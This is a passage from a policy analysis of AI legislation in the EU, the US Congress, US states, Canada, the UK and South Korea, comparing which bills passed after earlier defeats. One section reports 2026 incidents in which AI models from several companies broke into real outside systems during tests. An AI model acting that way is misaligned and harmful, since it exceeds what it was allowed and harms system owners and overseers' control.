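| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
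| AI in machinery | High-risk duties in the AI Act itself | Equivalent duties under the machinery rules, by August 2028 |
| Fake intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | In force since 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The ban on systems that make such images covers a provider only if making them is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Other transparency duties for AI-generated content still applied from 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

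The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, which define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set out providers' duties. *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* reports that the timetable for these models also stayed the same, so the Commission's power to impose fines still took effect in August 2026.

Two nearby provisions did change, and the Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a type of binding decision. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can still rely on an adequate code to show that they comply. This makes little practical difference because the code was already voluntary.

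The other change gives the Commission's AI Office more power. When the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, only the AI Office now supervises the system. It can demand information, inspect company premises and impose fines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including AI in regulated products and systems used by the police.

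The official reasons for the delays help explain why they did not cover the model rules. The regulation says that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to enforce the high-risk rules. Neither problem affected general-purpose models much, since the code was ready and the Commission supervises their providers itself. Most of the leading companies had already agreed to follow the code, so they had less to gain from a delay.

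The rules for general-purpose models, which apply most heavily to the largest US developers, came through the amendments intact. That does not fit the view that the amendments were a surrender to Big Tech. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* attributes that view to critics and reports that others saw an attempt to protect people without driving developers away. The delays to the high-risk rules help anyone who sells or uses high-risk AI, which includes large US companies but also the European manufacturers and employers that have to comply.

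## Why has Congress passed neither a frontier AI law nor a ban on state laws?

Each side in Congress can block what the other wants, and they have not agreed on a trade. Republican leaders and much of the AI industry want federal law to displace state AI laws. Many Democrats, and some Republicans, refuse to give up those laws without strong federal duties in return. The first attempts at preemption included no such duties and failed largely because Republicans were split. A bipartisan draft included them in June 2026, but by then Democrats had reason to expect a better deal after the midterm elections.

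### Preemption, from ten years to three

The House passed the first version of the ban in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, with no federal rules in their place.

The budget reconciliation bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Provisions in a reconciliation bill must concern federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. States wanting a share of the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The change did not address the objection that people would lose protections they already had.

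Cruz then agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who wanted to protect children and musicians. The compromise cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

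That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost. But the 60-vote rule cannot explain the defeat, because it did not apply under reconciliation. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* blames opposition among Republicans.

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. They changed the bill they were attaching it to more than the terms they were offering. The defence bill also needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and leaders left preemption out rather than endanger the rest of the bill.

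Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House said it would not target laws that protect children or prevent fraud, which addressed part of Blackburn's objection. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Six months later, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order, and legislators had introduced more state AI bills than in the previous year.

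The next preemption proposal included some federal protections. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with its approach and to pass rules on children, intellectual property and free speech. This partly answered the complaint that preemption would remove state laws without replacing them, but Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described Republicans as divided over the plan. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged that a law would need bipartisan support to pass both chambers, as Mueller (2026) reported in *White House doubles down on AI bill*.

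### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious bipartisan offer on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call, their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

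Each change answered an earlier objection. States would lose their powers for less than a decade. Limiting preemption to development would leave most child safety and consumer laws in place, and the frontier duties meant that federal rules would replace the state ones. But Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) listed a California law on training data, and part of another on watermarking, among the laws the draft would displace.

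Her office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standard. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, objected that this would turn the minimum that states now require into a maximum. Three years is also a long time in this field, since less than two years passed between the veto of SB 1047 and Illinois's audit law.

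The draft failed to win over either party. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected it the day it was released, and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill.

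The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's Commerce Department provisions and narrowed its preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how the draft had also absorbed bipartisan bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, education and data centres. Dropping those parts may have helped, because a large package can attract votes but also gives more people something to oppose.

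The new bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the federal government. It would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules and receive incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

Some critics of the draft were impressed. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" but expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift". Because sponsors choose favorable quotes for their press releases, this shows only that some critics had softened.

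One objection in the same release came from the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If state duties lapsed when the president signed the bill and the under secretary then took 18 months to write the rules, developers would have neither state nor federal duties during those months.

### The federal safety bills

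Several safety bills that did not depend on preemption have also stalled, so it was not the only obstacle. Mollenkamp's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* describes some of those that followed the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium. These are the main proposals of the two years.

| Proposal and main sponsors | Mechanism | Fate by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 (Hawley, Republican; Blumenthal, Democrat) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced models before release | Not passed |
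| AI LEAD Act, 2025 (Durbin, Democrat; Hawley, Republican) | Product liability for harm caused by AI systems | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Safety frameworks, with three-year preemption | Discussion draft; frontier rules moved to the FRONTIER Act |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, July 2026 (Warner, Democrat) | Developers give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release | Introduced, not passed |
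| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed verifiers, with narrower preemption | Sent to two House committees, not passed |
| AI Safety Board bill, 2026 | A federal AI safety board | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat) | Ban on superintelligent AI and its precursors, a pause on advanced development and a new federal department | Not passed |

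The bills differ most in who would judge whether a model is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would assess how the largest companies manage their risks. Senator Mark Warner's bill would give a federal intelligence agency the model itself and fine companies at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The Sanders-Casar bill would forbid a whole class of systems, so no one would judge them case by case.

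Supporters of federal rules disagree about which rules they want. Someone who thinks no company can safely build superintelligence may see little value in an audit, while many who support audits would oppose a ban on superintelligence. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that Casar later called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

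### Did the 2026 incidents open a window?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four break-ins by its Claude models. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases.

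These were clear focusing events. They were sudden and visible, the companies confirmed them, and they involved the loss of control that frontier bills are meant to address. If such events are enough to produce a law, Congress should have passed one or come close.

According to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026), members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development by mid-September, although progress might still be slow. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, again called for federal law to include a kill switch.

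The timing suggests that the incidents did not lead to the main bills. Warner introduced his on 21 July, the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility, as part of an agenda that also covered jobs, competition and infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but its sponsors had published the draft in June. The incidents may have sharpened the Act's final text and probably drew more attention to it, but they did not prompt Congress to start work on it.

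California faced the same incidents, and Newsom signed the state's two laws on AI auditors in September. But both bills were already well advanced, the legislature had to finish by 31 August, and one party controlled both chambers and the governorship. The laws also imposed much lighter duties than the FRONTIER Act would. This suggests that an incident most helps a bill that is already close to a final vote, and no federal frontier bill was.

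It is too early to tell whether the incidents will lead to a federal law. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress took 17 months to enact the Oil Pollution Act. Members had argued for years about oil spill liability, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The final act left the state laws in place. By 5 December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, and members had spent much of that time campaigning. The AI incidents caused no known deaths, so they may have put less pressure on Congress than a disaster would.

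### Did the White House accord use up the window?

The main federal response that autumn was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

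There is a good case that the accord ended the opportunity to pass a frontier AI law. Legislators who did not want to vote on a bill could now say that the companies had already agreed to audits. The accord also gives Trump a reason to reject a stricter law, since an executive who thinks existing rules already address part of the problem will accept less regulation in a new one. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could abandon them once public attention moved on.

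The opposite argument is that the accord made a law easier to pass. Audits had been among the most disputed duties in the state bills, and the companies have now accepted a form of them. Once a company has a safety team and an auditor, a law requiring both costs it less, and it benefits if competitors must have them too. SB 53 likewise turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. If the companies miss their deadlines, supporters of a law can also cite that as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough.

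So far, the second argument looks stronger, because demands for binding rules continued after September, when they would probably have faded if the accord had satisfied Congress. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter asking the candidates for Senate majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation that includes third-party evaluation from their first day. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

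But Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are Democrats who already wanted federal rules, and the election gave them a new reason to speak up. Better evidence would be how Republicans who showed interest in a law before September vote on one in 2027, and whether those who vote against it cite the accord.

### Why the obvious trade has not happened

Supporters of preemption need Democratic votes, and supporters of safety duties need Republican ones. A bill that combines the two could attract both parties, depending on how much preemption it contains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Democrat values federal duties at 3, broad preemption at −5 and narrow preemption at −1, while a Republican values them at −1, 4 and 2. A bill with duties and broad preemption is worth −2 to the Democrat and 3 to the Republican, so only the Republican supports it. With narrow preemption, the bill is worth 2 to the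 Democrat and 1 to the Republican, so both support it. This illustrates what Obernolte and Trahan gained by narrowing their draft.

| Bill | Value to the Democrat | Value to the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Broad preemption alone | −5 | 4 |
| Duties with broad preemption | −2 | 3 |
| Duties with narrow preemption | 2 | 1 |
| Duties alone | 3 | −1 |

Duties with narrow preemption are the only option that leaves both sides better off than no law. But the Democrat may still prefer to wait. If the Democrat sees a 75% chance of winning the election and then passing duties without preemption, waiting is worth 2.25 (0.75 × 3), slightly more than the 2 from accepting narrow preemption now.

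Lieu's remarks in June fit this explanation. He agreed that regulation was urgent but said House Democrats would have their own framework ready by the end of the year, for when they controlled the chamber. He also objected to the draft itself, so waiting for the election was probably only part of his reasoning.

Each new state law also gives Democrats more to lose from preemption, so they have reason to demand more in return for it. Companies with more state rules to follow, meanwhile, have more reason to want a single federal standard. Illinois's audit law therefore strengthened the Democrats' position and increased the industry's interest in a deal.

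Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who leaves office in January, said Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it" because technology companies fund politicians' campaigns, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). This could help explain why Congress has passed no safety law, but not why companies have repeatedly failed to get a ban on state AI laws, one of the things they most wanted from Congress. Campaign money may be more effective at blocking bills than at passing them.

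### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Every bill in the table will lapse that day unless Congress passes it first. No ban on state AI laws is in force.

The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes, including the FRONTIER Act, which has to get through two House committees. Four of its six sponsors sit on one of them, Energy and Commerce, but Republican leaders controlled the agenda in 2026. Democratic leaders could take up the bill, replace it with the framework that Lieu's commission was preparing, or remove the preemption altogether.

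Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Democrats will therefore probably need Trump's signature, and his administration has asked for preemption since 2025. Those who waited for the election can now make the first offer, but a bill that imposes duties without preempting state laws may be no easier to pass than before.

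Must-pass bills would only partly solve this. Democrats could fund federal AI testing through a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, but the budget rules would probably exclude a requirement to publish safety frameworks. The defence bill could include that requirement, but like most bills it needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

Several senators want new committees for AI. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee in the Senate, and Van Hollen a joint one with the House. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would model hers on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. A specialised committee could settle disputes over which existing committee handles a bill. But the atomic energy committee is an awkward model because, in the history Baumgartner and Jones describe, it promoted nuclear power for decades. In the House, two Democrats and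 a Republican are forming a caucus on AI safety. A caucus can build support for bills but cannot send them to the floor.

Public opinion has made inaction harder to defend. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That question combines two issues, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on frontier models. A more direct Quinnipiac poll, cited by Newsweek, found that 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Neither result shows whether voters would accept preemption of state laws in exchange for federal guardrails.

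## What separates the bills that passed later from those that did not?

When a defeated technology bill later became law, its sponsors had usually at least partly addressed the objections of the person who blocked it. Narrowing the bill was not enough on its own, and neither a new governor nor a shocking incident reliably helped. The evidence is thin because there are only about a dozen cases, and several of them influenced one another.

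The best comparisons with SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on workplace software, children's chatbots and driverless trucks. Gavin Newsom vetoed bills on all three subjects, and legislators brought each subject back while he was still governor. None of these bills concerns frontier models, so they are analogies, and they are better evidence of how to get Newsom's signature than of how to regulate catastrophic risk.

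### The "No Robo Bosses" bill

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have regulated software that employers use to score workers or recommend decisions about them. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), he objected to making employers send notices about even the most harmless tools and to broad restrictions, such as a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding new ones.

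McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947. He dropped the advance notices to workers and the notices to job applicants, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill still limited the use of customer ratings when it was prepared for a hearing on 10 June, eight months after Newsom had singled out that limit. McNerney had removed it by the next committee hearing on 23 June.

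Other parts of the bill became stricter. The table compares SB 7 as Newsom vetoed it with SB 947 as it stood at the second hearing.

| Provision | SB 7 | SB 947 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer uses the software | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | Dropped |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed |
| Firing or discipline based mainly on software | A person must review the result and any other relevant information | A person must investigate independently, and the employer cannot use a result it cannot corroborate |
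| Predicting workers' behaviour to make decisions about them | Allowed | Banned |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 brought back the ban on predicting behaviour that legislators had removed from SB 7 before passing it. Business groups complained that the new bill "undoes many amendments taken in SB 7".

McNerney had weakened the parts of the bill that Newsom objected to, while strengthening it where they agreed. Newsom's veto message had shared the concern about software that disciplines or dismisses people, which the new rules on human review addressed. A bargaining model that ranks bills only from mild to strict would not capture this combination of changes.

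The new version also won more votes. The Assembly had passed SB 7 by 45 to 17, and it passed SB 947 by 53 to 14, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, the last day he could.

Newsom did not get everything he had asked for. The privacy agency's main duties for automated decisions do not apply until January 2027, so nobody could yet have judged how well they worked. Perhaps that objection had never mattered much, or perhaps the politics of AI and jobs had changed. Newsom had issued an executive order in May on preparing workers for disruption by AI, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the law as one of several worker protections.

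### Chatbots and children

SB 1119, signed in 2026, is less obviously the successor to AB 1064, vetoed in 2025. Both deal with companion chatbots, which can carry on a relationship with a user over many conversations. AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering children one that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or engaging in sexual conversations.

The Senate had already narrowed AB 1064 before it reached Newsom (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). He vetoed it because he still thought it could unintentionally ban children from using AI companions. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, and promised to work with legislators on a new one the following year. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, described the two decisions as largely a victory for technology groups.

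SB 1119 meets the test for a successor to AB 1064. It addresses the same harms and requires companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging much the same behaviour. Its three authors include Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, according to the Office of Sen. Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. But it also draws on Padilla's earlier bill, SB 243, and its framework came from a proposed ballot measure.

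That measure came from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the campaign group that had sponsored AB 1064. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes how child safety groups attacked it, partly because they wanted the legislature to write the rules, and how its backers then halted it. The measure probably still helped the bill. A leading developer had endorsed a framework with risk assessments and audits, which made it harder to argue that such rules were unworkable.

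The legislators behind the bill replaced the ban with many duties. The version before the committee in July would have required companies to assess risks to children, offer parental controls and limit a child to two hours a day by default. Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. WilmerHale reports that the law Newsom signed on 10 September requires independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer harm sue. California now requires audits of companies that offer companion chatbots to children, but not of frontier model developers.

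SB 1119 imposes more duties than AB 1064 and has more ways to enforce them. Newsom signed it because it left out the feature he had rejected in AB 1064.

### Driverless trucks

In 2023 and 2024, Newsom vetoed bills that would have required a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, backed both. In his first veto message, quoted in FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California*, he called the bill "unnecessary" because existing law let regulators write the rules.

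In 2025 Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 33. CalMatters reported that the bill would have banned driverless trucks only from delivering goods directly to a home or business, and no longer covered every driverless truck above 10,001 pounds. She hoped the narrower ban would appeal to Newsom.

He thought that regulators should decide when driverless trucks were safe, and AB 33, though narrower, would still have taken part of that decision away from them. The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7 (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 33*, 2025), the same margin that SB 53 received three months later. LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that a senator had it moved to the inactive file, a list of bills set aside without a vote, on 9 September 2025. It does not appear to have moved again before the session ended.

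State regulators meanwhile adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. The Teamsters sued over the rules in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Days later Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test such trucks, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). These changes made the status quo less favorable to the union. The 2023 bill would have kept an existing requirement for a safety driver, whereas a future bill would have to take permits away from companies that are using them.

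The union had said it would keep trying until Newsom or his successor signed. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the dispute to reach the next governor, who takes office in January 2027.

The truck legislation is the most useful of the three comparisons because, like SB 947, it had strong union support, large majorities and a narrower second draft. The clearest difference is that McNerney removed what Newsom had complained about. But Newsom never had to decide on AB 33, so it is only an inference that he would have vetoed it.

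### Virginia and Colorado

Virginia is a test of whether a new governor is enough for a vetoed bill to pass. In March 2025 Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI used for important decisions such as hiring. He thought it would burden smaller firms and start-ups. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him in January 2026, and her party controlled the legislature. In 2019 California's new governor, Gavin Newsom, signed dozens of bills that his predecessor had vetoed, which suggests that HB 2094 should have come back quickly.

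Virginia's bill does not appear to have become law in any form. The main AI safety measure that the state enacted that spring, HB 797, only orders a study of independent verification. A new governor removes one obstacle, but the legislature still has to pass the bill again. Colorado's difficulties with a similar law may have made Virginia's legislators less keen to try.

Colorado's AI Act covers the same kind of discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 although he worried about how it would affect the industry. He expected legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, but he had no agreed text for the revision. Governor Hochul of New York, by contrast, settled her changes to the RAISE Act before signing it.

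A bill to narrow the Colorado law failed in spring 2025 because companies and consumer groups could not agree on it. Polis called a special session in August, but two rival rewrites also failed, and legislators agreed only to postpone the law to 30 June 2026. They have since faced pressure from a federal executive order that criticised the law by name and from a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026.

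In Colorado, the bill's opponents were the ones who had to try again after losing. Once Governor Polis had signed it, they needed a majority to change the law, and its supporters could protect most of it by refusing to agree. Colorado also shows that judging a bill only by its passage can be misleading, since a researcher who looked only at May 2024 would have recorded a complete success.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and South Korea

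Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act mainly concerned high-impact uses of AI, but ministers later proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems, so it is partly a frontier AI bill. It lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025 at the request of Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign as prime minister. Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said he would not bring it back in its old form.

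In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government promised legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers postponed it in 2025, partly because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and they do not appear to have introduced a bill since.

In both countries, which had no governor who could veto a bill, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. A proposal can therefore fail simply because ministers stop wanting it, without a vote and often without a detailed objection for supporters to answer.

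In South Korea, several AI bills lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 proposals into one AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. Most of the law concerns support for industry and duties for high-impact AI, but it also sets safety duties for models above a computing threshold. Combining the bills gave legislators who wanted industrial policy and those who wanted safeguards a reason to vote for the same text.

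### Scoring the cases

The next table shows how these cases and those from California, New York, Illinois, the EU and Congress score on eight possible predictors. The scores are judgements made after the results were known.

"Objection met" means the new text changed something opponents had publicly criticised. "Developer support" means at least one leading AI company backed the new bill or its main duties. "Law to copy" means another government had already enacted something comparable. A focusing event counts if it happened after the defeat and concerned the same subject. "Money" shows which side had well-funded groups behind it. A dash means there was no new text to judge, and a question mark means the evidence is too weak.

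| Case | Subject | Objection met | Narrower | Developer support | Law to copy | New officeholder | Focusing event | Public support | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 1047, then SB 53 | Frontier | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Against | Law |
| New York: RAISE Act, then its amendment | Frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Against | Law |
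| Illinois: audits dropped elsewhere, then SB 315 | Frontier | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Both | Law |
| EU: rules for general-purpose models | Frontier | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Against | Law |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Partly frontier | ? | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | Law |
| California: SB 7, then SB 947 | Analogy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | ? | Both | Law |
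| California: AB 1064, then SB 1119 | Analogy | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | ? | Both | Law |
| California: truck bills, then AB 33 | Analogy | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Both | Not law |
| Congress: moratorium, then defence bill | Partly frontier | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | For | Not law |
| Congress: June draft, then FRONTIER Act | Frontier | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Both | Not law so far |
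| Virginia: HB 2094 | Analogy | – | – | ? | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Against | No successor law |
| Canada: AI and Data Act | Partly frontier | – | – | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | No successor law |
| UK: promised AI bill | Frontier | – | – | ? | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | No bill |
| Colorado: AI Act | Analogy | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | ? | Against | Law, then delayed |

Illinois counts as having new officeholders because its legislators and governor had never rejected an audit. The counts below exclude Colorado because its law passed on the first attempt.

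### Which predictors separate the two groups?

Sponsors had at least partly met the objection in all six successful cases that can be scored on this, but in only one of the three failures that produced a new text. This factor separates the two groups better than any other in the table. The pattern also fits the ordinary returning bills that CalMatters followed in 2025, when Newsom rejected near-copies but signed a bill narrowed to meet his concerns.

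Narrowing a bill is a weaker predictor of passage. Five of the six bills that passed were at least partly narrower than their earlier versions, but so were two of the three that failed, and the chatbot law passed with more duties than the bill it replaced. A narrower bill can still contain the provisions that the governor dislikes.

Support from developers seems important, since every bill that later passed had it except SB 947. But OpenAI and other companies also wanted a single federal standard, and Congress has still not passed one. Most of the bills that passed had an existing law to copy, as did four of the six that failed. Such a law makes drafting easier and gives a governor a model to cite, as Hochul did with California's text, but it cannot make a reluctant government act.

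Focusing events appear in four of the six failures and only one of the successes, but this doesn't show that incidents hurt a bill's chances. The longer a proposal waits, the more likely an incident is to occur in the meantime. The British and Canadian proposals have been waiting since 2024 and early 2025, whereas SB 53 passed within a year of the veto, which left little time for an incident.

A serious incident is not enough to make a failed bill pass later. In October 2023, ten days after Newsom first vetoed a bill on driverless trucks, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian, and regulators suspended the company's permits. Newsom still vetoed the next truck bill. In Canada, a teenager killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told the police. Canada's AI and Data Act,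 which had already failed, was not reintroduced afterwards.

Even in the chatbot case, the timing is mixed evidence for the role of public pressure. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 six months after the suicide of Adam Raine, the California teenager for whom SB 1119 was later named. Pressure grew after the veto, with further cases and a letter from 42 state attorneys general, but Newsom had already promised a new bill.

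That promise suggests a ninth predictor, which is whether the person who blocked the bill asked for another one. Newsom did so when he vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064, and in his SB 7 message he described the kind of law he might accept. When he vetoed the truck bill in 2023, he said no new law was needed. This predictor separates his four cases perfectly, but anyone who searches four messages after learning the results will probably find something that does. It needs testing on vetoes whose outcome is still unknown.

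The FRONTIER Act shows the limits of these predictors. It scores well on most of them, but Congress did not pass it before an election that gave one side a reason to wait. If a new Congress passes a version of it in 2027, which is possible, it would join the bills that passed later.

### Why popularity explains so little

Americans strongly support AI safety rules in polls. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, 67% had a positive impression of independent organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom promotes such organisations, so its result deserves more caution.

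Broad public support cannot explain why some bills pass and others fail, because bills in both groups had it. Californians favoured SB 1047 by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it. Backers of AB 33 could cite polls showing that Californians were wary of driverless trucks. The failed moratorium on state AI laws is the only case in the table that clearly went against public opinion.

Popularity probably still helps to explain why nearly every bill that reached a final vote passed by a large margin, and why Newsom vetoed bills while agreeing with their aims. Most poll questions are about safeguards in general, so they do not measure whether people would accept a weaker bill, or whether a legislator would lose votes for opposing a bill.

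### What campaign money can and cannot explain

The largest political funds in this dispute are newer than some of the bills. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta announced its own fund for California politics the same month. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

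None of these funds existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so they cannot explain the veto, although lobbying and older donations might. They also did not stop later laws. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress, but Hochul signed his bill a month later. Illinois passed its audit law during the 2026 campaign with no votes against it in the House.

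Money could still have influenced the content of those laws. Hochul insisted on large cuts to the RAISE Act, and a governor who expects to need donors may prefer a bill that large companies will accept. But Newsom had obtained similar concessions on SB 53 through ordinary negotiation, so the New York cuts do not prove that the new funds had an effect.

Election results would be a poor test of political funds' influence. The funds often support candidates who are already likely to win, which inflates their success rate, and they can spend heavily on advertisements that never mention AI. Leading the Future also supports candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory in November 2026 does not show whether its spending achieved its aims. Better evidence would be legislators changing their votes on an AI bill after a fund had spent money in a nearby race.

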